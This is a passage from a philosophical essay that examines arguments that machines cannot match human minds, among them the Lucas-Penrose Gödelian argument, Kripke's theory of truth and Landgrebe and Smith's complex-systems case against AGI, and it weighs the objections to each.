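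Universality poses a difficulty for step 3. Ana and Ben never leave English, so they do not reach a richer language that a machine writing English would lack. They also have no consistent general theory of truth that the formal system is missing. English has a general truth predicate and faces the paradox, which the formal language avoids by having no such predicate.

Saul Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) uses an example to show how badly fixed levels fit ordinary speech. John Dean, the White House lawyer, says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same of Dean. Each means to include the other's remark, so on Tarski's scheme each would have to be speaking one level above the other, which is impossible. Yet the exchange may make sense. If Dean has also said one plainly true thing about Watergate, then Nixon's remark is false, and Dean's is true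 provided that everything else Nixon said about Watergate was false.

Kripke then built a language that contains its own truth predicate and allows sentences to lack a truth value. At the start, the word "true" applies to nothing. Sentences without the word, such as "Snow is white", get their values from the facts. At the next stage, "true" applies to the sentences that came out true, so "'Snow is white' is true" is also true. Each stage settles more sentences and never reverses an earlier result. Kripke proved that if the process continues far enough, beyond all the finite stages, it eventually stops changing anything. At that point, "true" applies to exactly the true sentences.

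Tarski's proof does not rule this out because Kripke gave up the classical assumption that every sentence is true or false. The liar sentence never gets a truth value. Neither does "This sentence is true", although calling it either true or false would cause no contradiction. A logician looking at the finished construction wants to add that the liar sentence is not true, but that remark has no truth value in Kripke's language either, so the logician has to make it from outside the language. Kripke conceded that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us".

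A supporter of the meta-level argument can fairly point out that this last remark is about the language and that no one can truly make it in that language. But the logician makes it in ordinary mathematics, which other logicians have formalised. To rescue step 3, a supporter would have to show that people can step outside *every* language in this way, including the one they are using at the time.

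### Gödel's two theorems

Gödel's theorems are about what can be proved in a system F that meets three conditions. A mechanical procedure must be able to tell which sentences are axioms. F must be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation. F must also contain some arithmetic, and seven simple axioms about zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication are enough. The first incompleteness theorem (1931) states that F's language then contains a sentence that F can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel's own proof assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936. The theorem does not apply to arithmetic with addition alone or to Euclidean geometry in Tarski's formalisation, because neither contains enough arithmetic. Both are complete, and a mechanical procedure can answer every question in them.

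To build the undecided sentence, let Prov(x) abbreviate "some number codes a proof in F of the sentence with code x". Applying the diagonalization lemma to "not Prov(x)" gives the Gödel sentence G, for which F proves

G ↔ not Prov(⌜G⌝).

Suppose F proved G. Then F could check that proof by calculation and so prove Prov(⌜G⌝). But from G it would also prove ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true, because G is true exactly when F does not prove it.

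For the second theorem, let Con(F) abbreviate "no number codes a proof in F of 0 = 1". The reasoning in the last paragraph uses only elementary facts about strings of symbols, so it can be carried out in F if F has slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem needs. F therefore proves Con(F) → G. If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do. Hence no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency statement.

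Neither theorem identifies a truth that is unprovable in an absolute sense. If someone adds G to F as an axiom, the new system proves G in one line. Gödel's reasoning also contains nothing that only a person can follow, since *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) contains versions of the theorems, with Rosser's improvement, that a computer can check.

### Lucas's game

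Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued as follows.

1. A machine has a definite number of kinds of operation and of starting assumptions. Anyone with enough paper can write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules. Whatever arithmetic the machine can produce as true is then a theorem of a formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence that the machine cannot produce as true.
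3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this sentence is true.
4. So that machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind. The same goes for any other machine, and so minds are not machines.

If the argument works, the computational theory of mind is false. Lucas described it as a game in which the mechanist names a machine and Lucas then names something the machine can't do. The mechanist may then name an improved machine, but Lucas gets another turn.

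This is also how Lucas answered Turing, who had objected that people make mistakes too, and that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone them all. Lucas replied that he wasn't trying to show that minds are better. Machines outdo people at most arithmetic, and he admitted that failing on the Gödel sentence is trivial. But the mechanist claims that some single machine can do everything a mind can, so one failure is enough to refute the claim about that machine. The order of moves favours Lucas, but he still has to win against every machine, and each win depends on step 3.

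### Seeing that a system is consistent

The standard objection to step 3 goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1960. Gödel proved that *if* F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. A person can see that, but F proves the same conditional. To know something that F cannot prove, the person must also know that F is consistent. Putnam was writing before Lucas's paper appeared, and was objecting to an earlier version of the argument in a popular 1958 book by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. *Understanding, Expression and Unwelcome Logic*, by the mathematician Holub (2020), quotes him calling it a "misapplication of Gödel's theorem, pure and simple".

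People do have good grounds for believing that some systems are consistent. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers, including the principle of induction. Its axioms seem plainly true, and Gerhard Gentzen proved it consistent in 1936 using a principle that PA cannot prove. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) summarises the Lucas argument by noting that insightful people can intuit the consistency of "many" formal systems. But judging many systems is not enough, because Lucas must be able to judge whichever system the mechanist names, and experts have misjudged their own systems. In 1932 the logician Alonzo Church wrote to Gödel suggesting that the incompleteness results would not apply to a system Church had devised. Stephen Kleene and Rosser later proved that system inconsistent.

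If Lucas mistook even one inconsistent machine for a consistent one and declared its Gödel sentence true, he would contradict elementary arithmetic. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own Gödel sentence, so that sentence is false and elementary arithmetic can refute it. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, goes further and proves general theorems that imply the inconsistency of "Lucas's arithmetic", the body of arithmetic that Lucas's method would have him assert. The philosopher David Lewis had made the milder complaint in 1969 that perhaps no machine can produce all of that arithmetic, but Lucas had not shown that he could either. Lucas answered that he needed only one sentence at a time. That is true, but it doesn't help him when he cannot tell whether the system is consistent.

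Lucas anticipated the problem of consistency. He argued that people may use informal arguments from outside a system, and that a mind must assume its own consistency in order to think. The second argument is weak, because people can need an assumption that is false. He also argued that human contradictions are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them, while an inconsistent system can prove anything. He was right that people who notice they have contradicted themselves don't then accept any conclusion at all, but a machine can also make mistakes and correct them.

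The logician Hartley Rogers had suggested such a machine, which would adopt unproved statements as provisional axioms and drop them if they led to trouble. Lucas replied that the machine would still be following rules, so Gödel's method would still produce a sentence it could not assert. This reply fails for some machines of the kind that Putnam and E. Mark Gold studied independently in 1965. One such machine starts by accepting every statement of the form "no number has property P", where P is something it can check by calculation. It then tests 0, 1, 2 and so on, and withdraws any statement for which it finds a counterexample. It eventually withdraws every false statement and never withdraws a true one. Gödel sentences and consistency statements have this form, so the machine ends up with the right answer to each of them.

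This doesn't contradict Gödel, because no program can list the answers the machine will keep for ever. While it runs, nobody can tell in general which of its answers are final. Mathematicians are arguably in the same position. Lucas could respond with a more complicated sentence about the answers the machine never withdraws. But to know this sentence was true, he would have to know that the machine never settles on a falsehood, which is Putnam's objection again.

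### Adding the missing sentence

The mechanist might simply give the machine what it lacks. Artemov's paper includes a standard example, which starts from PA and keeps adding consistency statements:

S₀ = PA
S₁ = S₀ + Con(S₀)
S₂ = S₁ + Con(S₁)

S₀ cannot prove Con(S₀), but S₁ can prove it in one line because it is an axiom of S₁. S₁ can also prove S₀'s Gödel sentence, which follows from Con(S₀). However, S₁ has more proofs than S₀, so Con(S₁), the claim that no proof in S₁ ends in 0 = 1, is stronger than Con(S₀), and S₁ cannot prove it. S₂ can prove Con(S₁) but cannot prove Con(S₂).

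A short program can write out the axioms of all these systems. Together they form a system called S_ω, where ω is the first *ordinal* after all the finite numbers. (Ordinals continue the counting order past the finite numbers: 0, 1, 2, …, then ω, ω + 1, and so on.) Any proof in S_ω uses finitely many axioms, so it already belongs to one of the earlier systems. But S_ω is itself a formal system, so it cannot prove Con(S_ω). Adding that statement gives S_ω₊₁, and the process continues through ω + ω, ω × ω and far beyond. Lucas considered a machine with a built-in "Gödelizing operator" that adds the missing sentences automatically. He said a mind would take the operator into account and find a sentence that the improved machine still could not prove.

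I. J. Good examined this contest in *Human and Machine Logic* (1967) and *Gödel's Theorem is a Red Herring* (1969). A program can keep adding sentences up to any ordinal for which it has a notation, meaning a finite description of how to generate the axioms at that stage. To go further than the program, Lucas needs a notation for a larger ordinal, so the contest is over who can name larger ordinals. Church and Kleene proved in the 1930s that no single mechanical scheme names every ordinal that programs can describe, so for each machine there are some it cannot name. But people also find it harder and harder to invent notations as the ordinals grow, and there is no evidence that anyone could continue through all of them. If people could, that alone would show that they were not machines, and Lucas would not need Gödel's theorem.

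Climbing the sequence also requires more than consistent starting axioms. Let T be PA together with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". T is consistent if PA is, by the second theorem. But adding the true statement Con(T) to T produces a contradiction, because T proves that PA, and therefore T, is inconsistent. To add consistency statements safely, a person has to know that the starting axioms are *true*. Most mathematicians think they know this about PA, but they could not claim to know it about an arbitrary program.

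The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularised the phrase "jumping out of the system" in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He used it to mean noticing the pattern in what one is doing and stepping outside it, the ability the meta-level argument attributes to speakers. Hofstadter thought people have this ability, but only within limits. He concluded from the result about ordinals that, as systems become more complicated, everyone must at some point become unable to apply Gödel's method to them. He also pointed out that a program can rewrite parts of itself only by obeying its own instructions, and he thought people cannot get completely outside themselves either.

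Lucas held that a conscious being can reflect on its own performance and remain the same being, whereas a machine that takes its own performance into account becomes a different machine with a new part. S₁ is indeed a different system from S₀, but someone who reads Gödel and comes to accept Con(PA) has also changed, since she has a new belief. Lucas still counts her as the same mind, and by that standard a program that adds axioms as it runs is still the same machine.

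### Penrose's version

Lucas's game also assumes that the mechanist can say which machine a person is. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued that this might be impossible. Constructing a Gödel sentence for a system requires a thorough grasp of how the system works, and the system behind human arithmetic might be too complicated for any human to grasp. On this view a person might be a Turing machine but unable to find out which one. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help, but they would have to establish that the system was consistent as well as write the sentence down.

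Roger Penrose tried to avoid this difficulty in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In his new argument nobody has to inspect a program and judge it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets the argument out in steps, following David Chalmers:

1. Suppose that my powers of reasoning are exactly those of some formal system F.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So, on the supposition, F is sound. So is F′, which is F plus the statement that I am F.
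3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. But F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. I used nothing except my own reasoning and the supposition that I am F, and F′ has both of these.
6. F′ therefore both can and cannot reach the sentence. The supposition is false, whatever system F is.

The claim in step 2 that I know my reasoning is sound is the most obvious one to dispute. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and that nobody exposed the error until Percy Heawood did in 1890. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such slips, and that he meant only the results they regard as "unassailably" true. McDermott found this notion too vague to support the argument, with some reason, since many mathematicians presumably thought well of Kempe's proof for eleven years.

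Chalmers made the more damaging objection that believing in one's own soundness leads to a contradiction, whether or not one is a machine. A simplified example is the sentence "I will never unassailably believe this sentence". If I did unassailably believe it, it would be false. But I know that my unassailable beliefs are all true, so I can be certain that I will never unassailably believe it. That is what the sentence states, so I have now proved it and do unassailably believe it. The contradiction comes from assuming that I know I am sound. Penrose therefore has no grounds for attributing the contradiction in his own argument to the supposition that I am a formal system.

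C. H. Whiteley had used a simpler sentence of this kind against Lucas: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Anyone else can assert it without difficulty. If failing to assert a truth that others can see shows that a machine is not a mind, it is hard to say why the same failure should not count against Lucas. In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), Whiteley compared Lucas's whole procedure to "a kind of logical conjuring-trick".

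Penrose then concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate, and he proposed quantum effects in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. McDermott and Chalmers both observed that readers who reject the argument from Gödel have little reason to accept his claims about physics.

### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a more careful conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He stated it in terms of *diophantine* problems, which ask whether an equation has solutions in whole numbers (positive, negative or zero). For example, x² + y² = 2 has four such solutions and x² + y² = 3 has none. He said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses" every finite machine, or some diophantine problems are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no human reasoning could ever settle them.

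He considers all the arithmetic that people could ever prove, given unlimited time, and assumes that all of it is true. If no machine could generate exactly this collection, then the mind surpasses every machine. If some machine could, then by Gödel's first theorem there is an equation that has no solutions, although the machine never proves this. People could never prove it either, because the machine generates everything they could prove. The argument doesn't require anyone to identify the machine or judge its consistency, so Benacerraf's and Putnam's objections do not apply to it.

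Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine. He thought that human reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could never answer. But he recognised that this was a philosophical conviction, and that his theorems are compatible with the mind being a machine or surpassing every machine. Koellner (2018) studied formal theories with added symbols for truth and for what an idealised mind can know. Holub reports that carefully stated versions of mechanism are consistent in these theories, provided that PA is consistent. Logic alone therefore cannot rule out that we are machines whose program we could never identify.

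### What both sides idealise

A Turing machine never breaks down or runs out of tape. Lucas needs an equally idealised person, one who lives for ever and makes no lasting mistakes. In 1983 David Boyer objected that real people produce a finite amount of arithmetic in a lifetime, and a machine could store all of it in advance. Lucas dismissed this objection, arguing that what matters is what a person *could* do. That seems fair, since the mechanist idealises too. But evidence about real mathematicians doesn't show whether an ideal person would be consistent, or would ever run out of ordinals.

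Matching a machine to a formal system is also an idealisation. Lucas's retrospect *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003) concedes that Gödel's theorem "doesn't so naturally or obviously apply to machines". A machine prints symbols, and someone has to decide which of them count as claims about numbers. Different decisions can give different formal systems with different Gödel sentences. Daniel Dennett complained in 1972 that people don't go around uttering theorems either, since they joke, make slips of the tongue and contradict themselves. Chatbots also print jokes, quotations and errors. If every arithmetical sentence a chatbot prints counts as an assertion, the collection is almost certainly inconsistent, and Gödel's theorem places no limit on it. The theorem limits some narrower set of considered claims, which would be as hard to pick out for a chatbot as for a person.

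### Where logicians stand

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that the arguments of Lucas and Penrose fail. Their defenders include John Searle, who partly supported Penrose, and Crispin Wright, who endorsed related ideas from the standpoint of intuitionism, a school that ties mathematical truth to proof. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) calls the argument "quite contested" and says a core objection is that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound.

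Artemov challenges the argument by claiming that PA *can* prove its own consistency. The sentence Con(PA) is the claim that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. But the axioms of PA also fit unintended structures that contain extra "infinite" numbers, which code no real proof, and Artemov objects that Con(PA) covers these too. He replaces it with an endless list of separate statements: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not, and so on. He then describes a program that constructs a PA proof of any statement on the list, and shows that PA proves the program always succeeds. Given a number that codes a real proof, the program works out how complex the proof's formulas are and picks the partial definition of truth for that level. It then shows that every line of the proof is true by that definition, while 0 = 1 is not.

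Artemov says that this result dismantles the Lucas–Penrose argument, which seems too strong. He agrees that PA cannot prove the single sentence Con(PA), and Lucas needs only one unprovable sentence. Artemov also describes a simple program that passes the same formal test. If the number it receives codes a proof of 0 = 1, the program derives the required result from the contradiction, and otherwise it checks by calculation that the number codes no such proof. Its success gives no reason to trust PA. Artemov excludes it by requiring that the program come from a genuine informal proof, and he notes that the usual reading of Gödel's second theorem also depends on an informal judgement. Lucas could reply that he meant this sort of judgement. Artemov's work still suggests that a formal system can verify more about its own reliability than popular accounts of Gödel allow, but Putnam's objection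 remains the better reason to reject Lucas's argument.

Holub asks why people keep defending an argument that logicians have refuted so often. He thinks they have a different point in mind, that what a person means always goes beyond any particular way of saying it. Our grasp of the whole numbers, for instance, goes beyond any list of axioms for them. Holub accepts that point and thinks Gödel's theorem illustrates it well. But he denies that it refutes mechanism, because a system of rules too complicated for anyone to understand might still reproduce everything that people say. He adds that Gödel's theorem does not help with the practical problem of extracting such rules from a physical device or a brain, a task he considers close to hopeless.

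## The argument that human dialogue cannot be modelled mathematically

Gödel's theorems do not identify anything that people can say and machines cannot. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, look for a mathematical barrier elsewhere. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They start from the idea that a computer can do only what some mathematical model describes, whether a person wrote the model or a training procedure produced it. Their argument has four steps:

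1. There can be no mathematical models of the kind of behaviour that occurs in human dialogues.
2. So there can be no computer programs that implement such models.
3. A machine with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning general intelligence like that of human beings, would have to be able to emulate human dialogue.
4. So there can be no AGI.

Some AI researchers reject step 3 because they think a machine could be generally intelligent without conversing as people do. But steps 1 and 2 alone would establish the limit claim. These two steps are also bolder than Searle's argument, which allowed for a program that converses perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith set consciousness aside and deny that any program could converse that well, so the behaviour of machines can be evidence against their argument.

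They have a demanding kind of conversation in mind, in which the machine can keep talking for any length of time and its human partner doesn't have to make the special effort that people make with machines. The machine must also speak aloud, see its partner's face and gestures, and do more than answer questions.

### Three hurdles

Landgrebe and Smith describe three hurdles they consider insurmountable. Human dialogues don't meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model. They vary as much as human culture and behaviour do, so nobody could collect enough of them to train a machine. Much of what matters in a dialogue is implicit, so a recording contains the words but not how each listener interpreted them.

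One of their examples is "They caught a lot of fish in the stream, but one of them died." A reader has to work out whether "them" means the fish or the people. Silence needs interpreting too, since a pause can mean the conversation is over or that someone is trying to win a battle of wills. They also mention remarks about the conversation itself, such as "That was a strange conversation", said after some people have left the room. Ana and Ben's remarks over the soup were of this kind.

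People can handle new conversations even though they have encountered only a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so the variety of conversations doesn't by itself show that a machine couldn't. Landgrebe and Smith say that people do this by interpreting what they hear in light of their own intentions and experience, and that machines have neither. Even if people do it that way, that doesn't show it is the only way.

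People also face the hurdle of implicit content. They can only infer how someone has interpreted a remark from that person's facial expressions and reply. A transcript lacks the expressions but includes the replies, so it contains some evidence about interpretation. Only experiments can show whether a machine can learn enough from that evidence.

### Remarks that reach back

The remaining hurdle depends on a mathematical idea, the *Markov property*. A process has this property if the probability of its next state depends only on its present state:

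P(next state | all states so far) = P(next state | present state).

Snakes and ladders has the Markov property, because a counter's next square depends on its present square and the die, not on how the counter got there.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that dialogue lacks it. For example, Mary says something in round 7 of a conversation that Jack can understand only by recalling round 3. It reminds him of an experience that Mary knows nothing about, and he answers with that in mind. Mary finds the answer baffling, although it makes sense to Jack.

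The example shows that the last remark alone doesn't determine the probabilities for the next one. But a modeller can choose what counts as a state, and if the state is the whole conversation so far, it includes round 3. The 2019 paper itself describes a model of this kind, OpenAI's GPT-2, which predicts each word from the words before it, not only those in the last remark.

Jack's private memory isn't in the transcript, so including the whole conversation doesn't supply it. Mary doesn't have access to it either, but she can ask him what he means. A machine in her place would need to handle his answer after hearing it, without having predicted it.

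Landgrebe and Smith call such remarks "erratic". They compare them to the decay of an atomic nucleus, a random event unrelated to what came before, and conclude that nobody can model them. This is a poor comparison. Jack's answer *is* related to what came before, through round 3 and his memory. Physicists also have excellent models of radioactive decay, which the paper elsewhere gives as an example of what differential equations can describe. Nobody can predict when a particular nucleus will decay, but it is easy to write a program that produces realistic sequences of decays.

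### From dialogue to complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith made the argument much broader in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, published in August 2022. They argue that human intelligence belongs to a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that would run on a computer. The second edition (2025) has the same core argument.

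Reviewing the book in *Dialectica*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) lists the seven features it attributes to complex systems. The parts of such a system come and go, and different kinds of part interact in different ways. All four basic physical forces act together. Averages don't reveal the path the system will take, an outside source of energy keeps it away from equilibrium, and its boundary with its surroundings shifts. Small differences at the start can become large later. The weather and the stock market are familiar examples.

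The book claims that AGI is impossible "for mathematical reasons", which suggests a result like Turing's on the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can decide correctly, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. His proof covers programs that nobody has written yet. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that the book contains no such proof. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's own university, distinguishes two claims:

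- There are no *currently known* mathematical methods for modelling complex systems.
- There *cannot be* any such methods.

The book's survey of existing methods supports the first claim at most, but its conclusion requires the second. To support the second, the book cites the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. That may be true, but it is a prediction about what mathematicians will achieve. Rapaport replies that people who lived long before calculus could not have imagined it either. He compares the argument to proving that no ladder can reach the moon, which doesn't rule out getting there by rocket.

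### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, put most of the weight on the feature concerning averages. A process is *ergodic* if following one instance for long enough gives the same average as looking at many instances at once. For a quantity X that changes over time, this means

lim (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X] as T → ∞,

where the left side is the average over time for one instance and E[X] is the average over all instances. One person who rolls a fair die thousands of times will average about 3.5, and so will thousands of people who each roll it once.

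They borrow an example of a *non-ergodic* process from Ole Peters's work on economics. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the gamble seems to pay 5 per cent a round. If the player starts with $100, the four equally likely results after two rounds are $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, as a factor of 1.05 implies, but three of the four are losses.

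In a long game, about half the rounds are wins, so the typical player's money shrinks by about 5 per cent per round, a factor of √(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9, or about 0.949. After 100 rounds, the typical player has about 52 cents, but a few enormous winners raise the average over all possible games to about $13,150.

This matters for AI because a training procedure adjusts a model until its average error on past examples is small. A small average error is a good guide to the model's later performance if new cases come from the same probability distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith claim that human behaviour is non-ergodic, so that new cases always come from a different distribution and a small training error does not guarantee good performance on them.

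But non-ergodicity doesn't mean that the distribution changes, as the gamble shows. A player's wealth is non-ergodic, yet round 1,000 follows the same rule as round 1. A program given data from a few hundred rounds can estimate the two factors and how often each occurs, and then simulate the game very well, including the ruin of the typical player.

Landgrebe and Smith warn that this simple example does not generalise to real complex systems, which they say lack recurring patterns. If so, the lack of patterns makes modelling impossible, and non-ergodicity adds nothing to the argument. It is also hard to believe that conversation lacks recurring patterns, since it has grammar, greetings and, as their own 2019 paper notes, turn-taking in apparently every culture.

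A different game is more like conversation. Half the coins in a bag land heads 90 per cent of the time, and the other half 10 per cent. Each player draws a coin and keeps tossing it. Over a long game, a player gets about 90 or 10 per cent heads, but the average over all players is 50 per cent, so the process is non-ergodic. Future players draw from the same mixture of coins as past ones, so a program that has learned from many players can work out, after a new player tosses three heads in a row, that the odds are 729 to 1 in favour of a heads-heavy coin. A program could use the history of a conversation to adapt to a speaker in the same way, although speakers differ in far more ways than these coins.

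Human behaviour does change in ways that the coins don't. People invent slang, and events happen that nobody has written about, so a model trained on old text can make mistakes. Engineers have to take this problem seriously. But success is still possible without a guarantee, and people have no guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith say that human brains respond well to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and as materialists they accept that brains are physical systems. They therefore need a reason other than non-ergodicity why no trained machine could do the same.

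### Predicting speakers and talking to them

In the 2019 paper, Landgrebe and Smith treat everything a conversation machine says as a prediction, which is accurate if it matches what people expect. Predicting exactly what Jack will say next might well require his memories. But two people can give different answers to the same question, and both can be good. The requirement that the machine's partner should not have to make a special effort does not include predicting a particular person's words.

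Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, develops this distinction into a general criticism. He finds two arguments in Landgrebe and Smith's work. The first is about coping with the world:

1. Some complex systems are impossible to model on a computer accurately enough for the task at hand.
2. People cope with such systems.
3. If people's brains were computers, people could cope only by modelling some of those systems that accurately.
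4. So people's brains are not computers.

Simon accepts premise 1 for the sake of argument but finds "cope" ambiguous. For example, nobody can predict whether it will rain on a particular street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so people pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. If coping means doing as well as someone with an accurate model, people don't cope and premise 2 is false. If it means getting by with rough rules that usually work, premise 3 is unsupported, because a computer can use such rules too.

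The second argument is that the brain is itself a complex system, so no model of it can be accurate enough for a program to emulate it. Simon replies that meteorologists may be unable to predict exactly when and where a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, a program that could not reproduce every choice of a particular person might still have human-level intelligence. He also compares such a program to a 1980s drum machine, which couldn't reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer but still made music.

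Simon admits that this doesn't show that anyone can build a program with human-level intelligence, only that the difficulty of copying an individual doesn't rule one out. He also questions whether digital systems lack the features of complex systems. A neural network changes during training and often gets stuck in one region of its possible settings, which is non-ergodic behaviour.

Rapaport's main reply is similar. Human intelligence covers a range, and a machine only has to fall within it. Rapaport argues that people don't need a mathematical proof that a self-driving car is safe if it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers. He adds that every useful model leaves things out. An animal that noticed everything around it would be overwhelmed, so incomplete models may be necessary for intelligence.

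The book's definition of an "adequate" model, as Simon quotes it, allows errors that don't matter for the model's purpose, so Rapaport is unfair to take "adequate" to mean perfect. But this definition makes the book's conclusion harder to defend. The conclusion holds only if every possible model would make errors serious enough to ruin a conversation, and the unpredictability of individual speakers doesn't show that.

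### What computers can do in principle

Some supporters of machine intelligence argue from general results about networks and physics. One such result is the *universal approximation theorem*, which George Cybenko, and Kurt Hornik with two colleagues, proved in 1989. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, and any margin of error above zero, some simple neural network with one layer of units between input and output matches the function to within that margin throughout the region. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network could apparently reproduce it.

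Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists, and that training on limited data may never find it. They are right, so the theorem doesn't prove that AGI is possible. They also object that the theorem requires a fixed function on a fixed domain, while the real world keeps changing. This objection is weaker for written conversation, where the possible inputs up to a given length form a fixed, finite set. The right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" does change, but engineers can retrain a model or include recent news in its input.

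In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed the stronger principle that a universal computer, operating by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. He had a quantum computer in mind. If a brain is a finitely realisable physical system, a computer could simulate it, including whatever it does in a conversation.

Landgrebe and Smith give three answers. They point out that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They argue that nobody could set up the simulation, which would require the equations and exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles and everything in the environment that affects them. They also object that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system, and would not be a model that could predict an open environment.

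The strongest answer, about 10²⁶ particles, shows that engineers can't use Deutsch's principle as a practical method. But it counts only against copying a brain particle by particle, and chatbots aren't built that way. The answer about a single path is weaker because it applies equally to people. A living brain also follows a single path, and no human being has a model that predicts the whole environment. If the simulation received the same sights and sounds as the original person, it would converse just as well.

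Landgrebe and Smith say that simulation may be possible in principle, although they claim the necessary models cannot be obtained in practice. This position is consistent, but weaker than the word "impossible" suggests. It also falls short of the limit claim, because such a simulation could be possible even if people never manage to build one.

### What happened after 2019

In 2019, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that "nothing close to dialogue emulation has thus far been achieved". This was a reasonable judgement of the systems they discussed. GPT-2 had answered only 4.1 per cent of questions correctly on the one dialogue-related task its developers tested. XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot that had talked with more than 660 million users, gave bland, repetitive answers and became less coherent as a conversation went on.

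But they also predicted that existing methods would never produce convincing conversation. For example, they argued that *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trying to maximise a score, could not work for open-ended dialogue. They said there is nothing to score in a conversation, unlike in a game of Go, which has a winner and a score that a computer can calculate.

Developers have since found a way to do it. They ask people which of several answers they prefer, train a second network to predict those preferences, and use its predictions as the score. Developers trained the original ChatGPT this way. The score is imperfect, since people can prefer a pleasing answer to a true one, but it made reinforcement learning usable for conversation.

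The book claimed that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network whose responses would suit any given conversation as a whole. ChatGPT appeared only a few months after the book was published, as *In Our Own Image* (2024) notes. By 2023, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably gave such responses, although he denied that it understood them. In later conversation tests, human judges often mistook language models for people.

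These developments don't refute the whole 2019 claim, because a typed conversation doesn't meet its requirement that the machine speak aloud and see its partner. But Landgrebe and Smith also argued that machines would struggle to interpret even single sentences, and much of their reasoning about variety and implicit content applied to text too. Language models have since done much of what that reasoning ruled out, so there is good reason to trust the reasoning less.

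Landgrebe and Smith now describe language models as partial models, which capture mostly correct syntax but not human cognition as a whole. They dispute the benchmark scores that companies cite, but concede that flawed benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible. They predict that tests with new material will show that models cannot handle token sequences absent from their training data.

Taken literally, this prediction is already false. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 words, far more than any training data could contain. Users constantly type sentences that are not in a model's training data, and the model usually responds sensibly. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean a deeper kind of novelty, but they would need to specify it before the tests. Otherwise they could dismiss any success by saying the material was not new enough.

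## Computational models that reason about meaning and about themselves

One way to test a claim that machines can never do something is to try to write a program that does it. A working program counts only against claims about the tasks it performs, and it settles nothing about consciousness. But researchers have written programs that work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, and others that inspect and change how they themselves run. According to the meta-level argument, machines cannot have these sorts of abilities.

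### What the computational theory of mind claims

Many people who build such programs want to explain human thought as well as imitate it. They usually accept some version of the computational theory of mind, which Hilary Putnam brought into philosophy in 1967. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam held that a mental state is defined by what causes it, how it interacts with other mental states, and what behaviour it leads to. Pain, for example, might be the state that injuries usually cause and that usually leads to wincing and a wish for relief. A Martian made of silicon could then be in pain if its circuits had a state with that role. Putnam compared the mind to a Turing machine whose table gives the probability of each possible next state instead of fixing one.

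Ned Block and Jerry Fodor found two problems with this in 1972. A machine table has finitely many states, but there seems to be no end to the thoughts a person could have. And anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, which is hard to explain if the two thoughts are separate states with no parts in common.

Fodor's solution was a *language of thought*, often called Mentalese. It has simple symbols such as JOHN, MARY and LOVES, and the meaning of a Mentalese sentence depends on its symbols and their arrangement. To believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a Mentalese sentence, and to reason is to transform such sentences by mechanical rules. Finitely many symbols can then produce endlessly many thoughts, just as a finite vocabulary produces endlessly many English sentences. If Fodor is right, a finite machine could also have thoughts about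 its thoughts, to any depth its memory allows.

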